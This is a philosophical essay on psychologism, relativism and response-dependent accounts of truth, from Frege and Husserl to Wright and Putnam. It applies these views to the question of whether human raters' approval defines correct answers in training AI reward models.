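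If Sigwart and Schlick are right, the answer "valid" is neither true nor false until somebody gives it. Once a rater gives it, its truth still depends on whether the argument's premises could be true and its conclusion false. Similarly, Newton's contemporaries could not have changed the orbits of the planets by approving a different law. Sigwart and Schlick's reply therefore removes the third realm but keeps the difference between being true and being taken to be true, and the case against defining correct answers by approval requires only that difference.

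Schlick went further about logic, arguing that an abstract idea has no object apart from the idea itself, so logical sentences are inseparable from acts of judging. On that view, there may be no independent fact about validity for the raters to get wrong. This is the part of his reply that could most help someone who wants to ground logic in the mind. But Schlick also held that we arrive at a logical sentence by setting aside everything individual and temporal in the act of judging. A record that seven in ten people chose "valid" one afternoon consists almost entirely of such details, so his method would discard most of the information that a reward model learns from.

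### "About" and "in virtue of"

Frege's two versions of the law of identity show that the law is not about people. Jack Meiland, defending Erdmann in 1976, pointed out that people might still be the reason it is true. He compared it to the laws of planetary motion, which are not about gravity but are true because of it. Similarly, a law of logic might not mention human beings and still be true for them because of their nature.

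This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that Frege's pair of sentences settles the matter. A defender of the definitional reading can also use it, granting that "the argument is valid" is not a statement about raters but maintaining that their approval makes it true.

Meiland's distinction removes an objection, but it gives no reason to think that approval makes the argument valid. We have good reason to think that gravity shapes the orbits, because a stronger pull would change them. When the developer replaces the first panel with logicians, a different answer wins, but burst pipes still wet streets, so the argument's validity has not changed. A relativist will answer that its validity for the panel has changed, but she must already assume relativism to say so, and Meiland's distinction does not establish it.

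Erdmann's position is also difficult to apply to raters. As Meiland reads him, Erdmann takes logical laws to describe the limits of what human beings can think. People can say that a law of logic is false, but in Meiland's view saying so does not amount to thinking it. On this view, a rater's words are poor evidence of what the rater thinks, and they cannot make an answer true.

Meiland also asked how, on Erdmann's view, we could come to believe that a different logic is possible if our own limits what we can think. In 1978, Remmel Nunn suggested an answer using the example of a computer built so that it always makes the same formal mistake. It cannot detect the mistake, because the faulty rule is one of the rules it uses to detect errors. We can understand how such a machine could exist, so we can understand how our own logic might not be the only one, even if we cannot state an alternative.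 The first panel's reward model is in a similar position with respect to "valid". Nunn describes the computer's rule as what *we* regard as a mistake, which leaves open whether we or the computer is right.

### Beings with another logic

Erdmann had restricted the laws of logic to human thinking as it is now, so Frege considered what would follow if we discovered beings who thought differently. They might need long induction to reach some truths that are obvious to us, but they would still reach the same truths. But suppose their laws of thought contradicted ours and led them to opposite results. A psychological logician, who treats the laws of logic as laws of how people think, could only report that one set of laws holds for them and another for us. Frege would call their thinking a previously unknown kind of madness and ask which side was right. The psychological logician cannot ask this,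 because the question presupposes laws of truth that are not psychological.

If we replace the two kinds of being with two panels, the report becomes "valid for them, not valid for the logicians", which is step (5) of the argument. Frege shows clearly enough how psychologism leads to that step. But calling the beings mad does not show that the relativist is wrong.

In 1907 Erdmann wrote that we know only from experience that we think and how we think. He added that human thought developed from simpler forms and may develop further, and that the species will not last for ever. He saw no reason to expect a different logic and claimed only that it was possible. This modest claim concerns how other minds might think, and Frege had already allowed that other minds might reject our laws of logic. Whether they would be right to do so is a separate question, and human evolution has no obvious bearing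 on it.

Frege admitted that logic cannot justify its most basic laws, because it justifies a law by deriving it from other laws. Travis, in *Logic’s Rule (Staying in the Zone)*, likewise holds that logical proof leads back to more basic truths and cannot justify them. Frege considered the suggestion that our nature forces us to accept the basic laws. He neither affirmed nor denied it, but remarked that it would explain why we take the laws to be true, not why they are true. He also said that he, at least, found it impossible to accept a law and at the same time wonder whether beings who reject it might be right.

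Even Frege's central statement against Erdmann begins "I can only say". By the end of the discussion, he traces the whole dispute to two conceptions of truth, one on which truth is independent of whoever judges and one on which it is not. He states his own position but gives an opponent who starts from the other conception no reason to abandon it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a similar assessment: Frege points out that psychologism amounts to a kind of relativism but does not try to refute relativism itself.

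One of Frege's arguments does create a problem for a careless relativist. Suppose each person had a private number one. If one person claimed that one times one is one, and another that it is two, we could only note that their ones had different properties. They could not argue over who was right or teach each other anything, because they would not be talking about the same thing. Similarly, if "valid" means "approved by my panel", then the first panel's "valid" and the logicians' "not valid" can both be true, just as one person can be hungry and another not. The answers are then compatible, contrary to the claim in step (4) that groups approve incompatible answers.

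A more careful relativist insists that both panels are judging the same claim, which is true for one panel and false for the other. Frege replies that making truth relative to a judge falsifies the meaning of the word "true". The relativist denies this, and the Foreword contains no further argument that would compel her to accept it.

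## Husserl's argument that psychologism leads to relativism

Frege thought that psychologism led to relativism, but unlike Husserl (1900), he did not claim to refute relativism itself. In the *Prolegomena to Pure Logic*, the first volume of *Logical Investigations*, Husserl argued that psychologism is a kind of relativism and that relativism is absurd. If he was right on both counts, the definitional reading faces a serious objection, because it also makes truth depend on facts about people.

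Husserl had once held a psychologistic view himself. In 1894 Frege attacked his *Philosophy of Arithmetic* as a work of psychological logic, and scholars still disagree about whether the review changed Husserl's mind. In *Psychologism*, Kusch (1995) explains why the two men expected different things from argument. Frege thought that logic cannot justify its most basic laws, so he had no argument to offer someone who rejected them, whereas Husserl thought that such a person contradicts himself by asserting anything.

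### Would logic be vague?

Husserl first argues that if logic rested on psychology, its laws would be vague, merely probable and about minds.

The psychology of 1900 offered rough regularities, such as the tendency of one idea to call up another. Rules of reasoning that rested on them would be rough too, but the rule "if all A are B and all B are C, then all A are C" is exact. Husserl's best illustration is John Stuart Mill's account of the law of contradiction, which says that two contradictory statements cannot both be true. Mill took the law to be a generalisation from experience, based originally on the fact that belief and disbelief exclude each other. But different people hold contradictory beliefs all the time, so the law would have to be about one person at one moment. It is then unclear whether it covers animals, or people in delirium or under hypnosis. If it covers only normal people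 in a normal state, Mill has to define "normal".

Anyone who defines correctness by approval has the same difficulty. "Raters approve it" doesn't specify which raters, how long they had or what instructions they followed. A developer can remove the vagueness by naming the panel, the date and the instructions, but an exact figure such as 70% approval then records only how that panel voted on that occasion.

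The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes two critics who thought the argument from vagueness begged the question. In 1910 Moritz Schlick reversed it, arguing that since inferences come from psychological processes and logical rules are exact, some psychological laws must be exact. J. J. Katz wrote in 1981 that the laws of logic might be the exact laws of psychology, with the rest of the field not yet exact.

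The reply succeeds because Husserl cannot assume that all psychological laws are vague when the dispute is about whether the laws of logic are psychological laws.

He partly concedes this, since he next supposes that exact psychological laws exist. Schlick's reply gives less support to the definitional reading, because it requires exact laws of thought beneath people's varied answers, whereas the definitional reading makes those answers the standard.

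### Would it be merely probable?

Husserl objects that even if psychological laws were exact, nobody could be certain of them. We establish laws of nature by induction from cases, and he points out that endlessly many formulas would fit the observations of gravity as well as Newton's does, within the error of measurement. If we learned the laws of logic this way, we could say only that contradictory statements are probably never both true, but Husserl thinks we can see that they cannot both be true. He adds that if all knowledge were only probable, that claim would itself be only probable, and so on without end, though he jokes that with luck the shrinking probabilities might settle above zero.

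The argument "If it rained, the street is wet; it rained; so the street is wet" is valid because, of the four combinations of true and false for its two component statements, only one makes both premises true, and the conclusion is true in that one too. Asking more people would add nothing. But if validity consisted in the approval of people in general, we would need to survey a sample of them. If 70 of 100 randomly chosen raters approved an answer, the usual 95% confidence interval for approval in the wider population would run from about 61% to 79%, and the next survey might shift it. A developer could avoid this uncertainty by letting only those hundred people define correctness, but then an answer they never saw would be neither correct nor incorrect.

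Gerardus Heymans, a psychologist and philosopher whom Husserl had criticised, accepted the consequence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he wrote in 1905 that all we can say for now about the law of contradiction is that probably all human beings reject contradictions. In his view, we know this better than other psychological laws only because we test it on ourselves every hour. In one respect, his caution now looks more justified than Husserl's certainty. Logicians have since built systems that allow some contradictions without everything following from them, and philosophers no longer assume that classical logic is the only one.

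But being unsure of a law does not make it a law about probabilities or people. Someone adding a long column of figures may be only 95% sure of her total, yet the correct total is a definite number that doesn't depend on her. Doubts about whether we have the right laws of logic fit the evidential reading well, because anyone who has them assumes that some laws are right.

### Would it be about minds?

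Husserl argues that if logical laws were psychological, they would imply that certain mental events occur. A rule of inference would state that, in certain circumstances, people who accept premises of one form feel compelled to accept a conclusion of another form, but no rule of logic is like that. Meiland's reply to Frege, that a law can hold because of minds without mentioning them, applies here too.

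Husserl's example of a calculating machine is more helpful. The machine displays the right figures, but an engineer would explain why a particular figure appeared by describing the mechanism. She would need arithmetic only to judge whether the figure is right. Husserl thinks that psychological laws would likewise explain the thinking of a person who never made a logical mistake, but that those laws would still not be the laws of logic.

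A panel of faultless logicians would be a group of such people. We would explain why they approved the right answers by citing their training and concentration, but neither makes an argument valid. Similarly, the details of a language model's training can explain why it answers "valid" without settling whether the answer is right.

### From psychologism to relativism

Suppose the laws of logic hold because of how human minds work. Human minds could have worked differently. There could then be another species with different minds, and different laws of logic would hold for it. Since the laws of logic limit which claims can be true together, the two species would also differ in what was true. Husserl calls this species relativism, the view that whatever a species must count as true, given its mental make-up, is true for that species. He distinguishes it from individual relativism, the view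 that whatever seems true to a person is true for that person, which he traces to the Greek thinker Protagoras. Soffer (1991), in *The critique of relativism in the prolegomena to the logical investigations*, notes that Husserl's main target is species relativism about the basic principles of logic, though Husserl means his criticism to reach further.

The weak step is from "could have been different" to "is different for others". A metal bar near Paris once defined the metre. The bar could have been longer, but a surveyor in Brazil who used a longer one would still have measured metres wrongly. A defender of psychologism could likewise hold that human minds settle the laws of logic for everybody, so that other beings who reject those laws are mistaken. Logic would then depend on human minds without being relative. Husserl passes over this possibility because he uses "relativism" broadly,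 for any view that derives logical principles from facts.

Anyone who gives this answer still has to explain why human minds set the standard for all others. Erdmann, who restricted the laws of logic to human thinking, did not explain this, and Husserl asks why he stops at differences between species. Peoples differ too, as do the sane and the insane, and individuals, so they would all seem equally entitled to their own truths, and so would two panels of raters that differ.

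### Plato's argument against Protagoras

In Plato's *Theaetetus* (169–171), Socrates argues that Protagoras refutes himself. Protagoras holds that what each person believes is true for that person. But most people believe he is wrong. They think that some people know more than others, which is why they look to doctors when ill and to captains in a storm, and that people often believe things that are false. Protagoras has to grant that they are right, and therefore that his own doctrine is false. His opponents do not have to grant him anything in return, because they never said that everyone's beliefs are true.

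The usual objection is that Protagoras has to grant only that his opponents' belief is true *for them*, and Socrates drops these words at the decisive step. With them restored, the doctrine is true for Protagoras and false for most other people, which is awkward for a teacher but not contradictory. Plato seems to have known that Protagoras might have a reply, because Socrates imagines Protagoras sticking his head up out of the ground to call them both fools.

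Plato's argument does work against a definition that leaves out "for them". Suppose a developer asks raters to judge the answer "A factual answer is true if and only if raters approve it", and they reject it. If the definition applies to itself, it is false. A defender can exempt the definition from its own test, but she then accepts that at least one claim is true for some reason other than approval. Or she can say that the definition is true for her and false for the raters, as Protagoras might.

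Husserl expected this last answer. He admits that he cannot persuade someone who says that relativism is true for himself and need not be true for anyone else, but he thinks it is enough to refute such a person. He insists that the law of contradiction is part of what "true" means, so it is nonsense to say that the same claim is true for one person and false for another.

### Six objections to species relativism

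Two of Husserl's six objections to species relativism again depend on the meaning of "true". If a claim could be true for humans and false for another species, the same claim would be both true and false. The other species might use the word "true" in a different sense, but then the two species would not be disagreeing.

He also objects that a species exists at particular times, so any truth that depended on its make-up would begin and end with it. The truth that 2 × 2 = 4 is not an event in time, unlike a person's act of judging it, which happens at a certain moment and has causes.

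Husserl next considers a world without humans. If all truth came from the human make-up, there would be no truth in such a world. But then it would be true that there was no truth, which is a contradiction. Yet geologists describe a world before humans without contradicting themselves. The relativist can answer with Sigwart's view that only assertions can be true or false. A world without people would have rocks and seas but no assertions, so nothing in it would be true or false.

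The next objection is that, under relativism, a truth could rule out the existence of what made it true. A species might have a make-up that forced its members to deny that any such make-up existed. By the relativist's rule, it would then be true for them that the make-up did not exist, even though the make-up made this true. The same problem arises if a panel of raters approves the answer "Nobody has ever asked people to rate AI answers". If approval makes answers true, then nobody ever asked the panel for a rating, and it cannot have approved anything.

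Finally, Husserl argues that if truth is relative, so is the world, because the world is what the truths are about. A change in animals' minds would then change the world that those animals evolved from. He mocks this as a game in which "man evolves from the world and the world from man".

While criticising Sigwart, he makes a more general point: whatever truth is relative to has to exist.

If an answer is true relative to what a panel approves, there must be a fact about what the panel approved. If that fact is not relative, the relativist has admitted a truth that does not depend on approval. If it is relative, a second panel has to approve the claim that the first panel approved the answer, a third has to approve the claim about the second, and so on.

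Husserl finds a similar regress in Erdmann's definition of truth by general agreement. To know that a claim is true, we would have to know that everyone agrees with it. But "everyone agrees with it" is also a claim, so we would have to know that everyone agrees with that too, and so on.

The relativist's best course is to treat what people approve as a plain fact from the start, one that doesn't itself depend on approval. This is consistent but hard to defend. A rater's choice of answer last Tuesday is an ordinary past event. If there can be a plain fact about that, it is hard to see why there can't also be one about whether it rained that day.

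### What "true for" might mean

Dagfinn Føllesdal objected in 1958 that Husserl's argument from the meaning of "true" is circular, because it rejects relative truth on the ground that truth is absolute. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy endorses this criticism and extends it to Husserl's objection about time. It also reports that many recent reassessments find the arguments of Frege and Husserl question-begging. However, *Logic, Science and Philosophy from the Husserlian Criticism of Psychologism* (Vargas, 2026) calls Husserl's defence of objectivity decisive.

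Føllesdal's charge is fair against the arguments he criticized, but it does not apply to the regress, which does not assume that truth is absolute. To start the regress, one only has to ask whether the relativist's facts about people are relative too.

In 1977 Meiland showed how a relativist could avoid contradiction. He treated "true-for-humans" as a single expression that does not break down into "true" and "for humans". Under the law of contradiction, a claim then cannot be both true-for-humans and false-for-humans, but it can be true-for-humans and false-for-Martians. Similarly, the answer "valid" can be true-for-the-first-panel and false-for-the-logicians.

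It is hard to say what "true-for-the-first-panel" means. If it means only that the first panel approves the answer, everyone can accept it, and relativism amounts only to the observation that people disagree. If it means something more, the relativist has to explain what, and she cannot do so by starting from ordinary truth and adding a qualification.

In 1905, Wilhelm Jerusalem had instead denied that two totally different species could judge the same claim. He argued that what someone judges cannot stay the same while the act of judging it changes, so no single claim would be true for one species and false for the other. This avoids the contradiction by giving up the disagreement, which step (4) of the argument about approval depends on. It also has little bearing on raters, who belong to one species and usually share a language.

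John MacFarlane's *Assessment Sensitivity* (2014) offers a more developed account of relative truth. On his view, the truth of some claims depends on who assesses them, as well as on who makes them, where and when. If Ann says that liquorice is tasty and Ben hates it, Ann can correctly call her claim true and Ben can correctly call the same claim false.

MacFarlane explains this in terms of what people ought to do. If Ann later stops liking liquorice, she should take back her earlier claim, even though it was true by the taste she had when she made it. The fact that she once believed it would not explain why she should take it back now. Plato's argument also doesn't apply to MacFarlane's view, because he argues for relativism only about particular kinds of claim, such as claims about taste, so the theory itself can be true in the ordinary way.

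But it fits the wet street example badly. Suppose a rater approves "valid", then hears about the burst pipe and changes her mind. She realizes she had missed a counterexample, whereas someone who stops liking liquorice doesn't think she had overlooked anything about it. The rater already knew what "valid" means. Her standard has stayed the same, and her first answer was wrong by that standard.

### The cost of relativism about facts

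A relativist can therefore be consistent, but relativism about history or arithmetic has consequences that are hard to accept. Suppose a group rejects the claim that the *Titanic* sank in 1912, and the claim is false for them. Ordinarily, it is true that the ship sank if and only if the ship sank. If the relativist keeps this connection, the sinking itself becomes relative, and so do the deaths of about 1,500 people. If she drops it, "true for the group" no longer has anything to do with what happened to the ship.

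Arithmetic has similar connections. Suppose two boxes hold six eggs each, and a group approves the answer that there are thirteen eggs. If that answer is true for the group, the relativist has to say what happens when its members hand out the eggs one by one and twelve people get one. She can say that this result is relative too, and then that the number of people is, but she will have to keep making more facts relative. Husserl thought for a related reason that nobody could be a relativist about logic alone. Anyone who makes the law of contradiction relative makes every other truth relative too. Whether liquorice is tasty has few such connections, so relativism about taste commits the relativist to little else.

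### The feeling that something is obviously right

The feeling of self-evidence is the closest thing in Husserl's book to a rater's approval. Many logicians of his time held that we recognise a true judgement because it strikes us as obviously right. Logic would then have to find out when this feeling arises, and Alois Höfler's *Logik* of 1890 gave it that task. A rater who chooses an answer because it seems obviously right relies on the same feeling.

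Husserl concedes to this view that a claim is true if and only if somebody could judge it to be true with self-evidence. This resembles step (3), with possible insight in place of actual approval. But he denies that the two halves of this equivalence mean the same thing, and he interprets "could" very broadly. Some truths are about numbers with trillions of digits, which no human being could ever take in, so "could" must cover any conceivable mind. No survey of human feelings would reveal what such a mind would find evident.

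Husserl then asks why a feeling should have any authority over truth. If self-evidence were merely a feeling that accompanied some judgements, as pain accompanies a burn, one person might feel it about a claim and another about its opposite, and nothing could settle who was right. Consulting normal people in normal conditions would not help, because they make countless correct judgements without any such feeling. Husserl holds instead that self-evidence is the experience of truth itself, much as seeing is the experience of something that is there. Nobody can see what isn't there, so two people cannot have genuine insight into claims that contradict each other.

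On this account, the raters who found "valid" obvious had no insight, however sure they felt. But Husserl does not explain how they could have told insight from a feeling of certainty. Schlick, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, accused him of contradicting himself. Husserl denies that a feeling can guarantee truth, yet when a relativist doubts him, he asks how anyone could reasonably assert anything after losing faith in what is self-evident. Schlick thought that the only self-evidence anyone has is the psychological kind, and that Husserl was therefore relying on the feeling he had dismissed.

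Wilhelm Wundt, a founder of experimental psychology, objected that Husserl argues in a circle by calling the laws of logic self-evident and then explaining self-evidence by the validity of those laws. Husserl could break the circle by saying that we perceive their validity directly, but Wundt thought this would lead him back to psychologism, because perceiving is a psychological process. Arne Naess added in 1954 that whether a particular logician has this kind of insight is a factual question about the logician, not a question of pure logic.

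Schlick and Wundt were right that Husserl, like everybody else, had to trust what struck him as evident. But he could have trusted the feeling of self-evidence as a guide to truth, without supposing that it makes anything true, if he had been willing to admit that it sometimes misleads. He wanted something that could not mislead, so he counted only the cases in which the feeling was correct as self-evidence. A rater who feels certain cannot tell from the feeling whether hers is one of those cases. She can test an inference by looking for a case in which the premises are true and the conclusion false, although she will then have to trust her judgement about that case too.

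## Definitions of truth by the judgement of suitable or ideal people

Step (4) of the argument is that no group of raters is privileged. Few people would accept that in the wet street example, because they would trust the logicians over the first panel. They might do so because logicians are better at finding out whether an argument is valid, or because the logicians' approval is what makes it valid.

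In Plato's *Euthyphro*, Socrates raises the same question about the gods. Euthyphro defines a pious act as one that the gods love. Socrates objects that one god may hate what another loves, which would make the same act both pious and impious. According to Benjamin Jowett's summary in the Project Gutenberg edition, Socrates then amends the definition so that an act is pious if all the gods love it. This removes the contradiction, but it leaves open whether the gods love pious acts because they are pious or the acts are pious because the gods love them.

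Euthyphro admits that the gods love pious acts because they are pious, and Socrates thinks this refutes the definition of piety as being dear to the gods. A thing is being carried because somebody carries it. Likewise, an act is dear to the gods because they love it, and they don't love it because it is dear to them. So if being pious were just being dear to the gods, the gods could not love an act *because* it was pious.

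With raters in place of gods, the question is whether they approve an answer because it is correct, or whether it is correct because they approve it. People on both sides can accept the following biconditional:

x is correct if and only if suitable raters in suitable conditions would approve x.

This is more plausible than step (1), which makes no exception for raters who are tired, careless or ignorant of the subject. What it implies about truth depends on what "suitable" means and on whether an answer is true because suitable people would judge it true, or they would judge it true because it is.

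### Tests for which half comes first

The philosopher Crispin Wright devised four tests for such definitions. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Primary and Secondary Qualities* explains them using the definition that something is red if and only if suitable observers in suitable conditions would judge it red. Suitable observers have normal eyesight, know what "red" means and are paying attention. Suitable light is the kind found outdoors, out of shadow, at noon on a cloudy summer's day.

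Wright thinks that if judgement makes things red, anyone who understands "red" should be able to see that the biconditional is true just by thinking about it. The conditions must also have real content. If "suitable" meant "whatever it takes to get the colour right", the biconditional would be trivially true, and so would a similar one about any subject. The conditions also can't presuppose which things are red. Finally, there must be no better explanation of why the biconditional passes these tests than that judgement makes things red. Pain fails this last test. People who judge that they are in pain are right because they feel it, not because their judgement produces the pain.

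Wright concludes that colour passes the test but shape does not. A square table looks like a different shape from each side of the room, so an observer has to walk round it to judge its shape, and the table has to keep its shape while she walks. That condition already presupposes a fact about the table's shape. Several observers could look from different sides at once, but we would still trust a ruler over their judgement. We know from experience, not from the meaning of "square", that what looks square usually measures square.

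Creating the right conditions can also change the thing people are judging. Suppose a red chameleon is sitting on a green carpet in a dark room. Turning on the light makes it go green, so observers in good light would call it green, although it was red in the dark. Similarly, a remark may be funny in a dull meeting because nobody there expects a joke, but it wouldn't be funny in front of a panel hired to rate it. Wright's solution is to put the conditions first, so that *if* conditions are suitable, then the chameleon is red if and only if observers judge it red. But this revised formula doesn't cover a chameleon in the dark, or an answer that no suitable rater ever judges, and most of the answers a reward model scores are never judged by one.

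### Response-dependence

Mark Johnston introduced the term "response-dependent" in 1989. According to *Response-Dependence* (Yates 2008), he applied it to concepts that depend on, or are interdependent with, concepts of our responses in specified conditions. "Nauseating" is an example, since nobody could explain its meaning without mentioning nausea.

Johnston later argued, much as Socrates had, that even "red" is not response-dependent in the strict sense. We ordinarily think that a tomato is disposed to look red to people because it is red. If "red" just means "disposed to look red to normal people in normal conditions", then we are saying that the tomato is disposed to look red because it is disposed to look red, which explains nothing. Peter Menzies and Philip Pettit replied that we may only mean to explain why it looks red on a particular occasion. The tomato looks red this morning because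 it is disposed to look red, just as a glass breaks when dropped because it is fragile. Yates is not sure that this works, because it is disputed whether dispositions cause anything.

The logicians' verdict on the wet street is easier to explain. They approved "not valid" because they thought of the burst pipe. If "not valid" meant "disposed to win the approval of logicians", we could still say that they approved the answer because it was the kind of answer they approve, but that would explain much less than the burst pipe does.

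"Approve" is also ambiguous. Yates distinguishes defining the good as what people would approve of from defining it as what they would judge to be good, which uses the word "good" in its own definition. Most developers ask raters for the second kind of judgement. Suppose a rater is told to choose the correct answer. If "correct" means "what suitable raters would choose", and she is one of them, she has been told to choose whatever she will choose. Wright thinks this kind of circularity is harmless for colour, because he wants to know how judgements and facts are related, and isn't trying to define "red" for people who lack the concept. But the rater needs something to base her judgement on. She can judge a colour by how the thing looks and a question of fact by the evidence, but then the evidence seems to be what makes one factual answer better than another.

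### Four questions for the same raters

How much "suitable" can mean without meaning "gets it right" varies a good deal with the question.

| Question | Conditions that don't mention the right answer | A condition that would guarantee it |
|---|---|---|
| Is this joke funny? | Speaks the language, catches the references, hasn't heard it before | Has a good sense of humour |
| Is this reply rude? | Has lived for years among the people involved, knows how they are related | Knows which replies are rude there |
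| Is this act wrong? | Knows the facts, reasons logically, has no stake in the matter | Has the right moral principles |
| Is 91 prime? | Knows what "prime" means, has paper and plenty of time | Makes no mistakes in arithmetic |

Jokes suit the definitional reading best. If everyone who met the conditions in the middle column found a joke funny, it would be odd to insist that it wasn't, and no independent measurement could show that they were wrong. Euthyphro's side of the argument is therefore plausible here. But people who meet all these conditions still find different jokes funny. We can't choose among these people by requiring a good sense of humour unless we can explain what that is without mentioning which jokes are funny. *Relativist Dispositional Theories of Value* (Egan 2012) describes this failure to converge as a recurring problem for theories that define values by our responses.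 Perhaps a joke that divides suitable people is funny for some of them and not for others, which would be relativism, but only about humour.

Whether a reply is rude also depends on people, but hardly on the panel judging it. In the symposium *Dispositional Theories of Value* (Smith, Lewis and Johnston, 1989), Smith recounts an example from Philippa Foot. By the rules of etiquette, a letter written in the third person calls for a reply in the third person, and someone who replies in the first person breaks the rule even if he has no wish to follow it. The rule exists because people expect each other to follow it, so a panel that had never seen a formal letter could get it wrong, just as an unrepresentative panel could misreport what a community finds offensive. A reply may also be rude in one office and friendly in another, but this doesn't make truth relative, any more than different weather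 in two cities does.

Wright applied his tests to the moral judgement that a remark by Jones was culpably insensitive. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he required the judge to examine Jones's motives and the foreseeable consequences, to make no mistakes of fact or logic, and to be morally suitable, for instance by accepting the right moral principles. The last requirement fails two of his tests, because it presupposes moral truths and comes close to guaranteeing the right verdict. Without it, a sadist who is well informed, logical and attentive would qualify as a judge.

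Campbell (2018) tries to avoid this by making the judge informed, rational and benevolent. We may be able to describe benevolence without moral terms, as wanting other people's lives to go well. But some people think justice can require punishing a murderer even when this benefits nobody, and they would not accept a benevolent spectator as the final judge. Choosing benevolence over justice as the mark of a good judge means taking a moral position. Jaffro, in *Are moral reasons response-dependent?*, objects to the comparison with colour for a different reason. Seeing red is a reaction to an object, but a responsible person reaches a moral verdict by weighing several considerations.

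Simon Blackburn added that if everyone came to think it permissible to maltreat animals, it would still be wrong, and everyone would simply have deteriorated. Most people share his reaction, which is hard to reconcile with the view that approval makes acts right. But people who react this way have our present attitudes, so their reaction cannot by itself show that anything beyond those attitudes makes cruelty wrong.

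Whether 91 is prime does not depend on how people react. It is 7 × 13, so it is not prime, but many people would guess that it is because it isn't divisible by 2, 3 or 5 and doesn't appear in the multiplication tables they learned at school. Every composite number below 121 is divisible by 2, 3, 5 or 7, so a rater has to try only those four primes. Raters with paper and plenty of time would usually get this right, but that is a fact about people, which nobody could discover by thinking about the word "prime". If we add that the raters make no mistakes, the biconditional holds, but only because we have described people who get the answer right. Division also explains their agreement much better than the idea that their agreement made 91 composite. Arithmetic therefore fails Wright's tests for much the same reason as shape does.

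So for arithmetic and logic, some groups are privileged in that they are more likely to be right, and the second half of (4) is false. That half is more plausible for humour, because suitable people disagree about what is funny even when none of them has made a mistake.

Yates describes another way to identify suitable conditions, which comes from Pettit. When people disagree about a colour, they look for the cause, and they learn to discount judgements made in conditions that regularly produce disagreement, such as dim light. Similarly, if raters given half a minute disagree far more than raters given ten minutes, a developer could discount the hurried verdicts without knowing which answers are right. But raters can also agree in poor conditions. In the wet street example, hurried raters might agree on "valid", and more time might divide them because some would think of the burst pipe.

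### Fixing one panel

In defining red by human judgement, Wright counts only the judgements of people who are *actually* standard observers, with eyes as they are now. Philosophers call this restriction rigidification. If everyone became unable to tell red from green, tomatoes would still be red, because people with our present eyes would still judge them red. Without the restriction, the definition might seem to imply that tomatoes had stopped being red.

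A developer could do the same by naming a panel, say the forty people who rated her model's jokes in March 2026. A joke would then be funny if and only if those forty would have approved it. A comedian in 2050 would be wrong to call a joke funny if the forty would have hated it, even if her audience laughed. Truth about humour would no longer vary between groups, so step (5) would not follow. But it would still depend on what those forty people found amusing, so it would be mind-dependent.

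This is tolerable for colour because most people's eyes work in much the same way, so another group of observers would give nearly the same verdicts. But another forty raters might laugh at quite different jokes. If the developer had hired them instead, different jokes would have counted as funny, and nothing about the jokes makes one group's verdicts better than the other's. David Lewis faced a similar difficulty when he defined a value as something we would be disposed to value under ideal conditions, because he had to ask who "we" are. In his 1989 symposium paper (reprinted in Lewis 1999), he denies that different things would have been values if we had been differently disposed, but admits that his theory "comes too close for comfort" to implying it.

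Fixing the panel can also make a real disagreement disappear. In an example of Sean Holland's, reported by Yates, we call acts good only if people do them out of duty, while the inhabitants of a planet much like ours call acts good only if they have good consequences. If each population fixes "good" to its own responses, the word has two meanings, and the two populations are not contradicting each other. But they seem to disagree just as moral philosophers on Earth do. Mark LeBar replied that if the inhabitants lack good grounds for their verdicts, we need not worry that their verdicts differ from ours, and if they have good grounds, it would be chauvinistic to insist on our own responses as the standard. His reply is reasonable, but it requires us to assess people's grounds as well as their responses.

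Peter Railton prefers not to fix the panel for moral goodness. He imagines people who reproduce by cloning and no longer care about kinship. Two of them share a taxi without knowing they are kin, and one would gain more from talking to a third passenger. We may think that he should talk to his relative, but Railton thinks we should accept that talking to the third passenger is better *for him*. On this view, "good" works like "bitter": what tastes bitter to one person may taste sweet to another. We avoid an arbitrary choice of panel, but cruelty then comes out good for any population whose normal members approve of it. (MacFarlane's relativism, by contrast, tries to let standards vary while keeping the disagreement.)

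If two developers each defined correct answers by the judgement of a different wet-street panel, their disagreement would again only seem to disappear. If the second developer chose the logicians because they make fewer mistakes about validity, she would also be relying on a standard that her panel could fail to meet.

### Where inquiry would end

Some philosophers have defined truth by an agreement that nobody has yet reached. In *How to Make Our Ideas Clear* (1878), the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce proposed that the truth is the opinion on which everyone who investigates is fated to agree in the end. This can differ from popular opinion, because he allowed that human perversity might delay agreement indefinitely, or even lead everyone to accept an arbitrary claim for as long as our species lasts. Even then, the truth would be what investigation would have reached if carried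 far enough. On his view, reality depends in a sense on thought in general, but not on what any finite number of people think.

Under Peirce's definition, a rater's approval would have no special status, since it might differ from the opinion that inquiry would end in. A developer who accepted this definition would have to treat ratings as evidence of that final opinion.

Socrates' question also applies to Peirce's own example. Astronomers and physicists measured the speed of light by several methods, and their results converged on the same figure as they improved those methods. The obvious explanation is that light has a certain speed. If so, the investigators agree because the figure is right, and we can accept Peirce's claim that careful inquiry leads to the truth without defining truth as its result.

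Peirce also considered lost facts. Either an odd or an even number of people crossed the Charles Bridge in Prague on 3 May 1500, but if nobody counted them, no amount of inquiry is likely to tell us which. Peirce replied that if a question is meaningful, we should not assume that investigation could never answer it. This is good advice for investigators, since people have often been wrong about what nobody would ever know, but it is much less convincing as a claim about the bridge. If no trace of the number survives, the definition implies that neither "odd" nor "even" is true.

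Hilary Putnam offered a more flexible version in *Reason, Truth and History* (1981), in which a statement is true if we would be justified in accepting it under ideal conditions. He compared these conditions to frictionless planes, which don't exist but can be approximated. This definition separates truth from what people are justified in believing at a given time. For example, people three thousand years ago may have been justified in believing that the earth was flat, but their belief was still false.

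In 1990 Putnam explained that he meant each statement to have its own ideal conditions, not that there was one set of conditions in which people would know everything. To judge "there is a chair in my study", it is enough to look in the study in good light, with normal eyesight and a clear head. This explanation makes "ideal" substantial in Wright's sense, and it helps with the bridge example, because someone standing there in 1500 could have counted the people crossing. But the number of people who crossed would have determined whether her count was odd or even.

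In 1982, the philosopher Alvin Plantinga found a more technical problem, similar to the chameleon example. Suppose a claim is true if and only if ideal inquirers with all the evidence would accept it if they existed. If such inquirers existed, they would accept the claim that they exist. That claim is therefore true by the definition, so they do exist. A definition of truth should not imply that such inquirers exist, so something must be wrong with this one.

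In the 1990s Putnam gave up the idea that truth is idealised justification. One of his examples was the claim that there are no intelligent extraterrestrials, which might be true even if nobody could ever establish it. He did not return to all his earlier views about truth, but he no longer thought that people must be able to justify a claim for it to be true.

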